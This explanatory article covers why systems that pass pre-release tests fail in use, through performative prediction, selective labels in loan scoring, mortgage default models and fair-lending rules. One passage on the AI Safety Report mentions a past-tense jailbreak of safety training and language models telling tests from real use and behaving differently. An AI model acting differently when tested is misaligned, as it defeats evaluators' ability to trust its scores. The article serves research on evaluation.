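# Why AI systems pass tests before release and produce bad outcomes in use

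## What a test before release measures, and what can change afterwards

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to sort job applications, and social media companies use them to find posts that break their rules. Chatbots answer questions on subjects such as health and money using language models, which are programs that learn how to write replies from large amounts of text. The organisations behind these systems normally test them before release, but some systems that do well on the tests still produce bad results in use.

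A pre-deployment evaluation is any test of a system before it affects real decisions or users. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the usual form, in which developers train a model on historical data, then score it on a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks, or on records they held back from training. An outcome statistic measures what happened to people after the system's release.

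A lender might evaluate a loan model on 10,000 past loans by checking how well the model's scores separate borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. The outcome statistic might be the share of newly approved borrowers who stop paying within two years. For a chatbot, the evaluation might consist of 500 written medical questions with an answer key, and the outcome statistic would be the share of real conversations about health, in the months after launch, in which the chatbot gave harmful advice. Developers often treat the evaluation result as a forecast of the outcome statistic, and how good a forecast it is depends on how closely the test cases resemble later ones.

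### The average behind a test score

In machine learning, a test score is an estimate of an average. Write θ (theta) for the model's parameters, the numbers that fix how it behaves, and z for a single case: an applicant's income, debts and payment history, say, together with whether the applicant repaid. A loss function ℓ(θ; z) assigns a penalty to the model's output on that case. D is a distribution, meaning a description of which kinds of case turn up and how often. The model's risk is its average loss over D:

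Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D.

A test on held-out records averages the system's losses on a sample from the distribution D. With enough cases, the result is close to the true average loss over D. When the cases in use come from a different distribution, which researchers call distribution shift, the test score is not guaranteed to be close to the average loss in use.

Treating D as fixed does no harm in weather forecasting, because a forecast of rain does not alter the rain, but a prediction about people can change what they do. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change people's behavior and so spoil the forecast. The effect can make a prediction more accurate or less accurate, as two of the paper's examples show. If a video site predicts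 that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it.

Performative prediction is the name for prediction of this kind, where using the model changes the people or events it predicts. The formal step is small. In place of a fixed D there is a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution that results from putting model θ into use. The performative risk is the expected loss of θ on the distribution that θ brings about:

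PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

Now let φ (phi) stand for whatever model or procedure was in use when the lender collected its test data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk in two:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

A good held-out test estimates the first term. The bracket is the change in risk that deployment causes, and it can't be measured from a sample from D(φ), however large. The equation is true by algebra, so it explains nothing by itself, but it shows which part of the risk the test leaves out. The bracket can also be negative, as with the video site, whose predictions come true more often because the site acts on them.

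A model can become more accurate while people become worse off. Suppose a lender charges a higher interest rate to anyone whose predicted risk of default exceeds 15%. One group of borrowers would default 20% of the time at the ordinary rate and 30% at the higher one, because the payments are larger. A model trained on past loans at the ordinary rate predicts 20%, so the lender charges the group the higher rate and 30% default. The lender sees that the model underestimated the risk and retrains it. The model now predicts 30%, the group still pays the higher rate, and 30% still default. The predictions are now right on average, but ten more borrowers in every hundred default than would have at the ordinary rate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mechanism, without these numbers, as one of the guiding examples in its survey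 of the field. Performative risk therefore matches an outcome statistic only when the loss measures the outcome people care about.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable when no other available model would do better on the data that its own deployment produces. They compare this to an echo chamber. A performatively optimal model is one with the lowest performative risk, PR(θ). A model can be stable without being optimal, or optimal without being stable. Stability is much easier to check, because data from deploying one model show little about how a different model would have performed if deployed.

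The theory gives conditions under which repeated retraining moves a model towards a stable point. Let ε bound how far the data move when the model's parameters move by one unit, let β bound how much a change in the data changes the slope of the loss, and let γ measure how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If ε is smaller than γ/β, each round of retraining reduces the model's distance from a single stable point to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. A lender whose model has reached that point could retest it on fresh data every year, find nothing wrong, and never learn that another model would have done better.

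### From 10% to 14% with the same model

For example, a lender might test a new model on old applications. The model approves 1,000 of them. The lender knows how all of those loans ended, and 100 ended in default, so the default rate in the test is 10%.

After launch the model again approves 1,000 people. By now some applicants have learned what raises a score (paying down a credit card just before applying, perhaps), and 200 of the approved borrowers got through that way without becoming any better able to repay. They default at 30%. The other 800 default at 10%, as before:

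800 × 0.10 + 200 × 0.30 = 80 + 60 = 140 defaults, or 14%.

The model has not changed. If the loss is 1 for an approved borrower who defaults and 0 for one who repays, the split above is 0.14 = 0.10 + 0.04. The test correctly measured the 0.10 loss for the old pool of borrowers, and the additional 0.04 comes from the response to the model.

Whether the lender could have corrected for this in advance depends on the kind of shift. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the mix of features changes but their relation to the outcome does not, from concept shift, in which that relation changes. If the launch had only attracted more applicants with high debts, honestly reported, the lender could have reweighted its old records to match the new mix, provided it knew the mix and had enough records of such applicants. The 200 borrowers look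 like good risks on paper, so the same score now goes with more defaults, which is concept shift. If nobody had yet learned to raise a score when the lender collected its records, reweighting can't correct for this, because the records include no one like these borrowers.

A recession could have produced the same 14%. Fybish and Susnjak call a shift endogenous when decisions based on the model cause it and exogenous when it would have happened anyway. Real shifts are often both, and Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the distribution at time t as a mixture:

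D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t.

Here P_t is the part of the world that the model does not affect, and α_t, between 0 and 1, is its weight. If the default rate is 14% under D(θ) and 18% under P_t, and α_t is 0.25, the lender will see a default rate of 0.75 × 14% + 0.25 × 18% = 15%. The lender cannot tell from that rate alone how much of the rise the model caused. The cause matters because withdrawing the model might stop the score-raising but would not end a recession. It also affects whether retraining helps. Lee and Zrnic prove that retraining on the latest data keeps up with slow outside change when the response to the model is not too strong. Their guarantee weakens as the outside change becomes fast and erratic.

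### Sources of a gap

Several things can separate a test score from an outcome statistic, and more than one may be at work in the same system.

- Outcomes can be missing from the test data, as when a lender knows about repayment only for the people it approved in the past (the problem of selective labels).
- The pool of people can change, because a launch, an advertisement or an economic downturn brings in applicants or users unlike those in the test.
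- People can change their behaviour in response to the system, as the 200 borrowers did.
- The system's decisions can feed back into later data, so that the next model learns only from loans that the last one approved.
- Effects can accumulate over many decisions, so that a flaw too small to notice in one of them does real damage to a person who meets the same model again and again.
- The test can measure the wrong thing, such as skill at exam questions when the danger lies in how a chatbot treats a distressed user.

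Chance has to be ruled out first as an explanation for the difference. If the true default rate had not changed and borrowers defaulted independently of each other, two samples of 1,000 loans would differ by four percentage points or more less than once in a hundred times. Two samples of 100 loans would differ by that much quite often, because the standard error of the difference is then about 4.6 points. Assuming independence also understates how much default rates can vary by chance, because many borrowers default together when, for example, a large local employer closes.

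The other is a difference in measurement. If the test counts a loan as defaulted once a payment is 90 days late, and the staff who compile the later figure count from 30 days, the default rate will rise even if people repay as before. Even identical data can support opposite verdicts. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool in the US criminal justice system that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was fair by a different standard, calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same rate of reoffending in each group. People have to agree on which measure to use before they can say that a system's results in use are worse than its test results.

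### The evaluation gap in general-purpose AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research by a large international group of experts, describes an "evaluation gap" as a central problem for language models and other general-purpose systems. Performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Bengio, Clare and colleagues think the tests tend to overstate usefulness. One study they cite found that an AI agent wrote working code that still needed considerable human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In another, AI slowed experienced programmers down by 19% on complex tasks, though they believed it was making them faster. The review's evidence stops before December 2025 and models have improved a great deal since, so specific results like these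 are more out of date than the reasons for the gap.

Bengio and colleagues give three such reasons. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, for instance because a model can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions or has already seen the questions in training. Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to what happens when many different users bring their own problems to a system. And testers cannot foresee every way a system can fail. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. The review adds that it has become more common for language models to distinguish a test from real use, a problem that loan models do not have. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its score is a less reliable guide to how it will behave in use.

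The review cites two studies to support its point about real users. In one, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to reply more warmly and compared each with its original on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. Warmth raised the chance of a wrong answer by about 7 percentage points on average, and by about 12 when the user's message expressed sadness. Scores on two popular benchmarks, MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for mathematics, barely changed, except that the smallest model's MMLU score dropped. Bengio and colleagues, who quote the study's headline range of 10 to 30 points, infer from this that some harms appear only during deployment.

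The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that a developer can miss a problem by running the wrong tests. Ibrahim and colleagues found every one of these errors without live users, using prepared questions of the kind a developer can run before release. A developer who relied on MMLU and GSM8K would have missed the problem. The result is still fairly hopeful, because adding the medical questions, or a sentence in which the user mentions feeling sad, could have exposed it.

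The second study comes from medicine. Bengio and colleagues write that models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 "real interactions". Their source is *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, Miller, Agnew and colleagues, 2025), in which 6,234 US clinicians checked a telephone agent from Hippocratic AI over about 307,000 calls. The share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 99.38% in the fourth.

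The 99.38% probably comes from a very large test in which clinicians played the patient, although the phrase suggests calls with real patients. A summary on Hippocratic AI's *Clinical Research* page does refer to real patient calls. But in *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture*, the company's announcement of that fourth version, the chief executive describes 307,038 "test calls" by clinicians whom the company hired, and mentions 1.85 million patient calls separately. *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a later paper on the same system, also separates clinicians' test calls from live patient interactions. For patients, the announcement reports satisfaction scores and longer calls, but no rate of wrong advice.

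## Loan default models tested on past borrowers

A lender can test a default model only on loans old enough to show whether the borrower repaid. Those records leave out everyone the lender turned down, since they had no loan to repay. The economy and the way lenders choose borrowers may also have changed by the time the lender uses the new model.

### Applicants who never got a loan

How badly these missing outcomes, the problem of selective labels, distort a test depends on what the lender knew when it decided. Write X for the applicant's details in the lender's data, y for whether the applicant would default, and a for whether the lender approved the loan. Statisticians say that outcomes are missing at random if

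P(a | X, y) = P(a | X).

Among applicants with the same recorded details, the lender is then no more likely to reject those who would default than those who would repay. The name is a little misleading, because a lender that rejects every applicant with a low income still meets the condition, as long as income is in the data.

If the equation fails, outcomes are missing not at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who reject people with a court judgment for debt, even when the lender's scoring model, which has no information about judgments, rates them as safe. Suppose that of every 100 applicants with a certain score, 80 have no judgment and default at 10%, while 20 have one and default at 40%. Staff turn away the 20, so the records show a default rate of 10% for that score. A new model trained on these records will predict 10%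 for all 100 applicants, and a test on the same records will confirm the prediction. If the lender then automates its approvals and lends to all 100, 16 will default.

When outcomes are missing at random, a logistic regression (the standard formula for turning an applicant's details into a probability of default) can in principle learn the right probabilities from approved borrowers alone. A test on those borrowers is still unreliable because an earlier model scored most of them as safe, so the test shows little about how the new model handles riskier applicants. Reweighting the records does not help with kinds of applicant the lender never approved.

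### Loans approved without a score

To measure the error in a test on past borrowers, researchers need outcomes for people whom a lender would normally reject. Kozodoi and colleagues had these outcomes for Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. Of the 39,579 loans that Monedo approved after scoring the applications, 39% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Monedo also approved 1,967 applications at random, without scoring them, and 66% of those loans went bad.

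Kozodoi and colleagues trained a model on the approved borrowers and measured its true accuracy on the random sample. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays, was about 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the lender used the model to approve the safest 20% to 40% of applicants, about 24% of the loans would be bad. The researchers then checked how closely a lender could have estimated these two values without the random sample.

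| Method of estimating accuracy | Typical error in AUC | Typical error in share of bad loans (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved borrowers only | 0.123 | 3.6 |
| Approved borrowers, reweighted | 0.128 | 3.2 |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 1.3 |

An error of 0.123 is very large for AUC, which has a useful range of only 0.5 to 1. These errors are root mean squares, which give the size of a miss but not its direction. Kozodoi and colleagues describe estimates from approved borrowers as too optimistic. Such estimates understate the share of bad loans because the riskiest applicants are missing from the test. The direction of the error in AUC is harder to predict. Once a lender has turned away the obvious bad risks, the remaining borrowers are more alike and harder to rank, which can push the measured AUC below the true one.

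The Bayesian evaluation in the last row includes rejected applicants in the test by simulating their outcomes. Suppose a new model would approve 100 people from a set of old applications. The lender approved 80 of them, and 8 defaulted. It rejected the other 20, each of whom had a 40% chance of default according to its old scores. A test on known outcomes gives a default rate of 8 in 80, or 10%. Bayesian evaluation randomly draws an outcome for each of the 20, with a 40% chance of default, and calculates the default rate among all 100. It repeats this with new draws until the average settles, in this case at 16%. The lender could get the same default rate without random draws by adding the 8 expected defaults among the rejected applicants (40% of 20) to the 8 known ones. Random draws are useful for measures such as AUC, which require a definite outcome for every applicant.

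The estimate from Bayesian evaluation depends on the old scores. If the 20 rejected applicants would really have defaulted at 60%, the true rate is 20%, and Bayesian evaluation has found only part of the gap. Such errors are likely because the old scores usually come from a model that itself learned from approved borrowers. Kozodoi and colleagues deliberately made the scores less accurate in simulations, and even very inaccurate scores gave better estimates than leaving the rejected applicants out.

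### Guessing what rejected applicants would have done

Lenders can also use rejected applicants to train the model, a practice called reject inference. The crudest version treats everyone the lender rejected as a defaulter. On Monedo's data, this lowered the model's AUC from 0.80 to 0.67 and raised the share of bad loans from 24% to 31%. Of the nine methods that Kozodoi and colleagues tried, only four ranked better overall than ignoring the rejected applicants.

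The best of the nine methods was their own, which guesses outcomes for only some of the rejected applicants. It first excludes those who least resemble approved borrowers, because a model trained on approved borrowers has little data on people like them. A simple model then labels only the remaining applicants with extreme scores, and it labels more of them bad than good. A more powerful model trains on the enlarged data, and the cycle repeats until Bayesian evaluation stops showing an improvement. The method raised AUC from 0.798 to 0.817 and cut the share of bad loans from 23.9% to 22.1%.

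This gain is real but modest. In simulations, the best versions of the method labelled fewer than a tenth of the rejected applicants. Labelling all of them made the training data look just like the full population of applicants, but errors in the guessed labels cancelled much of the benefit.

Better testing was worth more money than better training, according to the paper's estimates. The reason is how a lender decides what share of applicants to approve. The researchers assumed a loan of $375 at 17.33% interest, the average terms in US statistics on small consumer loans. A borrower who repays brings in $65. If the lender recovers half of what a defaulter owes, it loses $155 on each default, so it breaks even when about 29.5% of borrowers default. A lender that expects 27% to default and gets 33% loses about $8 a loan instead of making about $6.

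Kozodoi and colleagues used each testing method to choose the approval rate, between 10% and 50%, with the highest predicted profit. Choosing by Bayesian evaluation earned $29.27 more per loan, which they describe as a profit improvement of about 8%. Choosing by reject inference earned $2.97 more. The 8% is a share of the $375 lent, not an increase in the lender's existing profit. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's figure for the largest gain, 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on such a loan. The order of the two gains is probably more reliable than their size.

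### A lender that retrains on its own approvals

A simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues helps show whether the problem fades as a lender collects more data. The simulated lender enters a new market and receives applications in batches of 100, 70 of which would become bad loans. It approves 15 from each batch. It chooses the first 15 using a single score, like one from a credit bureau. It then trains a model on everyone it has approved so far, uses the model to pick the next 15, sees who repays, and retrains. This goes on for 500 rounds. A second model, which no real lender could build, learns from the outcomes of all applicants, including the rejected ones.

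The lender's model improved over time because its training data grew. But it stayed worse than the model trained on everyone, with a share of bad loans about 6 percentage points higher on average. Reject inference eliminated roughly a quarter of that difference. Some of the most common kinds of applicant in the population never entered the lender's data, so the model could not learn how they would behave.

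The lender's own tests, run on approved borrowers, estimated the share of bad loans at about 1.4%, but among new applicants it was about 21%. Both figures cover only the safest 20% to 40% of each group. The lender had already screened out riskier applicants before testing, so the safest third of its borrowers were much safer than the safest third of everyone who applied. Bayesian evaluation reduced the typical error from 20 percentage points to 9, which is still large.

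Nothing else in the simulation could have produced these results. New applicants always came from the same population, their behaviour and the economy stayed the same, and loans had no effect on borrowers' later credit scores. The comparison of Monedo's approved borrowers with its random sample is more realistic, but it isolates the cause slightly less well because any difference in when the two groups applied would also affect the result.

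The researchers then gave the simulated lender's staff information that the model lacked and let them overrule some of its decisions, which made the outcomes missing not at random. The test on approved borrowers was wrong by about 21 percentage points on average, however often staff overruled the model. An older method by the economist James Heckman, which models the approval decision alongside the default, beat the new form of reject inference once staff overruled more than about a fifth of decisions, but it performed very badly when they rarely did so. A lender often can't tell which situation it is in, because that depends on information missing from its records.

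### Mortgages that lenders expected to sell

The simulated lender always chose borrowers in the same general way. In the United States, real lenders' choices changed a great deal between 1997 and 2006 in the market for subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with a record of credit problems. Over that period, the share of new subprime loans that lenders pooled and sold to investors, a practice called securitization, rose from about 30% to almost 85%.

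Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that selling loans to investors took away lenders' reason to learn anything about a borrower that investors could not see. Investors saw the borrower's FICO score (a standard US credit score) and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value), but not what a loan officer might learn in an interview, for instance that the borrower was about to lose a job.

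Suppose such enquiries cost the lender $300 per application and prevent $1,000 in losses on average. A lender that keeps all its loans gains $700 by asking, but one that sells 80% of them bears only $200 of the losses, so it does better not to ask, provided buyers pay the same price either way. In Rajan and colleagues' formal model, buyers expect lenders to stop asking and pay less for the loans. But buyers can't verify what a lender learned about any one borrower, so a lender that did ask would get no more for its loans, and it still does better not to ask.

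Changes in interest rates fit this account. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. The spread of rates also narrowed, by about 7% a year among borrowers with low credit scores and about 2.5% a year among those with higher ones. This suggests lenders had stopped treating borrowers with the same low score differently. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), the final version of the study, also reports that interest rates became a worse predictor of default as securitization grew.

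The 2009 draft tests the effect on default models by fitting a logistic regression to loans made from 1997 to 2000 and applying it to later ones. The model predicts default within two years from the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and amount of documentation. For loans made in 2004, 13.9% of borrowers defaulted. The model's predictions were too low by 7.8 percentage points on average, so it missed more than half of the defaults. The average error grew to 14.7 points for 2005 loans and 25.5 points for 2006 loans.

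Among 2006 loans, errors were about a third smaller for borrowers with credit scores 70 points higher, and about 9% larger for loans with loan-to-value ratios 10 points higher. From 2003 onwards, errors were also much larger for borrowers who had given little or no proof of income and assets. Lenders would have learned the most from interviewing these borrowers.

Rajan and colleagues checked this interpretation in two ways. First, they fitted a model to low-documentation loans from the late 1990s and tested it on similar loans made in 1999 and 2000, when securitization was still fairly rare. The average error was close to zero. Second, they estimated how much of the later failure came from the fall in house prices. Refitting the model each year on all earlier loans reduced the errors to 8.3 points for 2005 and 15.1 for 2006. Adding the actual change in house prices over the two years after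 each loan, which no lender could have known, reduced them further to 4.9 and 6.1 points. By this measure, house prices account for about half of the error that remained after refitting.

### The Lucas critique

Rajan and colleagues present their result as a case of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument about models of the whole economy. Such models summarise how people behaved under the rules and incentives of the time. If a government changes the rules because of the model, people change their behaviour, and the relationships in the model no longer hold. Fitting the old data more closely doesn't help, because those data describe people who faced different incentives.

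The same arithmetic applies to the mortgage market as to the court judgments. Borrowers with a credit score of 620 in the 1997 data had also satisfied a loan officer, but in 2005 a borrower might have needed only the score. The early records were missing not at random, because they left out people whom loan officers had turned away for reasons not in the data. This did little harm while loan officers kept turning such people away, but the predictions failed once the officers stopped.

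Reliance on the models may have helped cause the change. Rating agencies assessed pools of loans with statistical default models that used reported facts such as credit scores. That gave lenders a reason to care only about those facts. In November 2007 the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%. Rajan and colleagues warn that bank regulations that rely on default models have the same weakness.

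### Similar failures after 2008

Private securitization, which has no government-backed guarantor, took in about 42% of new US first mortgages in 2006 and about 2% in the first nine months of 2019. If securitization alone had made default models unreliable, the models should have become reliable again after this collapse. Kiefer and Mayock (2020) tested this in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, using records of millions of mortgages made from 2004 to 2016 to borrowers with good credit as well as bad.

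Earlier tests had covered only privately securitized loans. In one of them, An and colleagues (2012) fitted a model to subprime loans made in 2003, and it underpredicted defaults on 2006 loans by roughly 40%, according to Kiefer and Mayock. In their own, broader test, Kiefer and Mayock fitted a separate model to each year's loans, then used each model to predict the number of defaults within two years among the loans of every year, which gives 169 combinations. They did this separately for home purchase and refinance loans. A positive error means the model predicted too many defaults.

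| Fitted on loans from | Tested on loans from | Model knows later economic conditions | Error, home purchase | Error, refinancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007 | No | −37% | −52% |
| 2007 | 2006 | No | +47% | +113% |
| 2006 | 2007 | Yes | −12% | −32% |
| 2005 | 2015 | Yes | +109% | +86% |
| 2009 | 2015 | Yes | +42% | +52% |

In the last three rows, the researchers gave the model the actual changes in house prices, unemployment and mortgage rates over the two years after each loan. This reduced the errors, but large ones remained. The last row matters most for the argument about securitization because both years fall after the private market had collapsed. Errors were small when conditions stayed much the same. A model fitted to 2012 purchase loans, without data on later conditions, was never off by more than about 20% for loans from 2013 to 2016.

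Kiefer and Mayock also tried a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the votes of many decision trees. It generally did worse than logistic regression, which suggests that logistic regression did not fail because its formula was too simple. However, the random forest was at some disadvantage because the data had few variables and it sorted loans into defaults and non-defaults using a cut-off that the researchers had chosen on 2004 loans. A model of the kind Kozodoi and colleagues used, with 2,409 pieces of information on each applicant, might behave differently.

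All of these errors concern the number of defaults, and a lender could miss them if it checks only AUC, which measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk. If every borrower's risk doubles, the order from safest to riskiest stays the same and so does the AUC, but the lender has twice as many defaults to pay for.

### Why the same loan becomes riskier

Kiefer and Mayock's main explanation is that default models rely on stand-ins for the causes of default. A high loan-to-value ratio, for example, contributes to default indirectly, by making it more likely that the borrower will end up owing more than the home is worth, which is called negative equity. A borrower with negative equity who loses income can't pay off the loan by selling the house.

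Their simplest version has two equations. In the first, default depends on whether a triggering event such as negative equity happens:

Default = β₀ + β₁ × Event + chance.

In the second, the likelihood of the event depends on what the lender knows at the start, x, for loans made in year s:

Event = δ₀ₛ + δ₁ₛ × x + chance.

The lender can't observe the event in advance, so its model links default directly to x, and the estimated coefficient is β₁ × δ₁ₛ. That coefficient changes whenever δ₁ₛ does, even if people respond to negative equity in the same way every year, so that β₁ is fixed.

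Survey data suggest that δ₁ₛ, the link between loan-to-value ratio and later negative equity, changes a lot. Kiefer and Mayock used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which follows the same US households over time. Around 2000, households with a loan-to-value ratio 10 percentage points higher were about 1 percentage point more likely to have negative equity two years later. For households surveyed in 2009, the difference was 5.3 points. If 30% of people with negative equity default, the higher ratio adds 0.3 points to the risk of default in the first period and 1.6 in the second.

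The estimated coefficients in the mortgage data changed in the same way. Among 2007 purchase loans, borrowing more than 99% of the home's value was associated with a default risk about 18 percentage points higher than borrowing less than 60%. Among 2016 loans, the difference was 0.9 percentage points.

Kiefer and Mayock offer the Lucas critique as a second possible cause of the failures, in a form that doesn't involve selling loans. How much people borrow depends partly on what they expect house prices to do, and the link between those expectations and actual prices shifts over time. But they object to the idea that private securitization explains the failures, because models kept failing without it.

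### How far the evidence settles the cause

The post-2008 failures show that a default model can fail without private securitization. They don't rule out securitization as a contributing cause before 2008, because different causes can produce the same kind of failure. Kiefer and Mayock's survey evidence establishes that the link between loan-to-value ratios and negative equity changed, but it doesn't measure how much of the models' error came from that change.

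Some of the evidence from Rajan and colleagues fits either explanation. They found the largest errors among borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, and took this as a sign that lenders had stopped making enquiries. But in Kiefer and Mayock's data, those two variables mattered far more in bad years than in good ones. A model fitted in good years would therefore underpredict defaults most for these borrowers, even if lenders had kept interviewing everyone.

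The defaults on loans made in 2004 are harder to explain by economic conditions. In the two years after that year's purchase loans were made, house prices rose by 21% and unemployment fell by 16%, according to Kiefer and Mayock's figures. Mortgage rates rose by about 9%, which would have hurt some borrowers with adjustable rates. Yet the model fitted to loans from 1997 to 2000 missed more than half of the defaults among the 2004 subprime loans. The borrowers had probably changed in some way that the reported data did not capture, and careless lending is a plausible reason. Rajan and colleagues can't prove this, because they never observe what lenders knew about borrowers, and they track securitization across the whole market instead of lender by lender. Anything else that changed steadily over the same years could have contributed.

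How a lender should respond depends on why the model's predictions failed. Rajan and colleagues warn that adding more years of data may make matters worse by mixing loans made under different incentives. Kiefer and Mayock found that a logistic regression's predictions were generally more stable when it was fitted to a mix of good and bad years, though the mix did little for the random forest. Both can be right, because a record that includes a past recession helps a lender prepare for another one but contains no examples of lending practices that nobody has tried yet.

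## Fair lending rules that can lower borrowers' credit scores

When a borrower defaults, their credit score falls and their next loan is harder to get. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) showed that, because of this, a lender can exactly follow a rule meant to make lending fairer between groups and still lower the average credit score of the group the rule is meant to protect. Kehrenberg and colleagues count this as a case of performative prediction, since the lender's decisions change the people it will later assess.

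### Equal approval rates and equal opportunity

Suppose a lender receives applications from two groups, A and B, and group A has lower credit scores on average. The lender sets a cut-off score for each group and approves everyone above it. With no fairness rule, it picks the cut-offs that maximize expected profit.

Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay. If 500 applicants from group B would repay and the lender approves 400 of them, it must also approve 80% of the applicants in group A who would repay. Under either rule, the lender makes as much profit as the rule allows.

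An auditor can check demographic parity on the day of the decision by counting approvals. Checking equal opportunity requires an estimate of who will repay, but both rules describe a single moment. Both are proposals from machine learning research, and Liu and colleagues note that cut-offs that differ by group may face legal challenges.

### When a loan raises a credit score

Write x for a credit score and ρ(x) (rho) for the chance that someone with that score repays. If repayment adds c₊ points to the score and default changes it by c₋, the expected change from a loan is

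Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)).

In their experiment, Liu and colleagues set c₊ to 75 and c₋ to −150, which gives Δ(x) = 225ρ(x) − 150. This is zero when ρ(x) is two thirds. A borrower with a 75% chance of repaying gains about 19 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 15.

A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even when the applicant has an 80% chance of repaying. If it loses ten times as much, it breaks even at about 91%. Lending to applicants whose chance of repaying is between two thirds and 80% would therefore raise their credit scores on average but lose the lender money. A fairness rule that pushes the lender to approve more of these applicants helps them, but it can harm borrowers if it pushes the lender to approve people whose chance is below two thirds.

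### The outcome curve

To get the effect on a whole group, Liu and colleagues add up the expected changes:

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x).

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, and τ(x) is the share of those people whom the lender approves. Rejected applicants add nothing to the sum because, in this model, a rejection leaves a score unchanged.

If the lender approves people in order from the highest score down, each additional borrower changes the sum by that person's Δ(x), so the slope of Δμ against the approval rate is the Δ(x) of the last person approved. The slope is positive at first, reaches zero at the borrower with a two-thirds chance of repaying, and is negative after that, so the curve rises to a single peak and then falls.

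For a made-up group A in five equal parts, the values are as follows.

| Share of group approved | Repayment chance of the last fifth approved | Average score change for that fifth | Average change for the whole group (Δμ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 75% | +18.75 | +14.25 |
| 60% | 60% | −15 | +11.25 |
| 80% | 40% | −60 | −0.75 |
| 100% | 20% | −105 | −21.75 |

Without a fairness rule, a lender that needs an 80% chance of repayment would approve 20% of this group, and the group's average score would rise by 10.5 points. Liu and colleagues use that rise as the baseline. Approval rates between 20% and about 61% raise the average by more than 10.5 points, which they call relative improvement. Rates below 20%, or between about 61% and 79%, raise it by less, which they call relative harm. Above about 79% the average falls, which they call active harm.

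Liu and colleagues prove that a lender free to maximise profit never causes active harm, meaning a fall in a group's average credit score, provided that every loan it finds profitable also raises the borrower's expected score. They consider this condition realistic for credit, because a lender can lose the whole amount it lent but gains only the interest. Individual borrowers in the group still default and lose points.

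### Passing the test and lowering the average

Suppose group A makes up a tenth of applicants. In group B, 80% of people have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 40% chance. Without a fair lending rule, the lender approves 80% of group B and 20% of group A.

Under demographic parity, the lender must use the same approval rate for both groups. Suppose a repaid loan earns one unit of profit and a default loses four. As the shared rate rises from 60% to 80%, each extra loan earns half a unit on average in group B and loses two in group A. Group B is nine times larger, so the lender still makes more profit overall and approves 80% of each group. An auditor would find identical approval rates, but group A's average credit score falls by 0.75 points, when it would have risen by 10.5 without the rule.

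Equal opportunity is less harmful in this example. The lender approves 90% of the would-be repayers in group B and must do the same in group A, which means approving about 76% of group A overall. Group A's average score rises by 1.8 points, so the group avoids active harm, but it still does much worse than it would with no rule.

Demographic parity would have helped group A instead of harming it if only half of group B had been profitable to lend to. The common lending rate would then have been 50%, and group A would have gained 12.75 points. Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, and that neither rule is always better than the other. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. This happens if most of that group's would-be repayers have very high scores, so that the lender already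 approves a larger share of them than of group B's would-be repayers.

The rules look better when a lender underestimates how well group A repays. Such a lender starts out approving too few people in the group, so it can approve more of them before the group's average credit score falls.

Liu and colleagues also describe a more direct approach, in which the lender decides how much profit it will give up and then chooses the approval rate that raises group A's average score most. In the example, the lender would approve 40% and lose a quarter of a unit on each additional loan. This only works if the lender knows Δ(x), the expected change in score for a borrower who has score x and receives a loan.

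### The experiment on credit scores from 2003

Liu and colleagues applied the model to a sample of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, which the Federal Reserve compiled. They compared Black and non-Hispanic white consumers, who made up 18% and 82% of their simulated population. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months.

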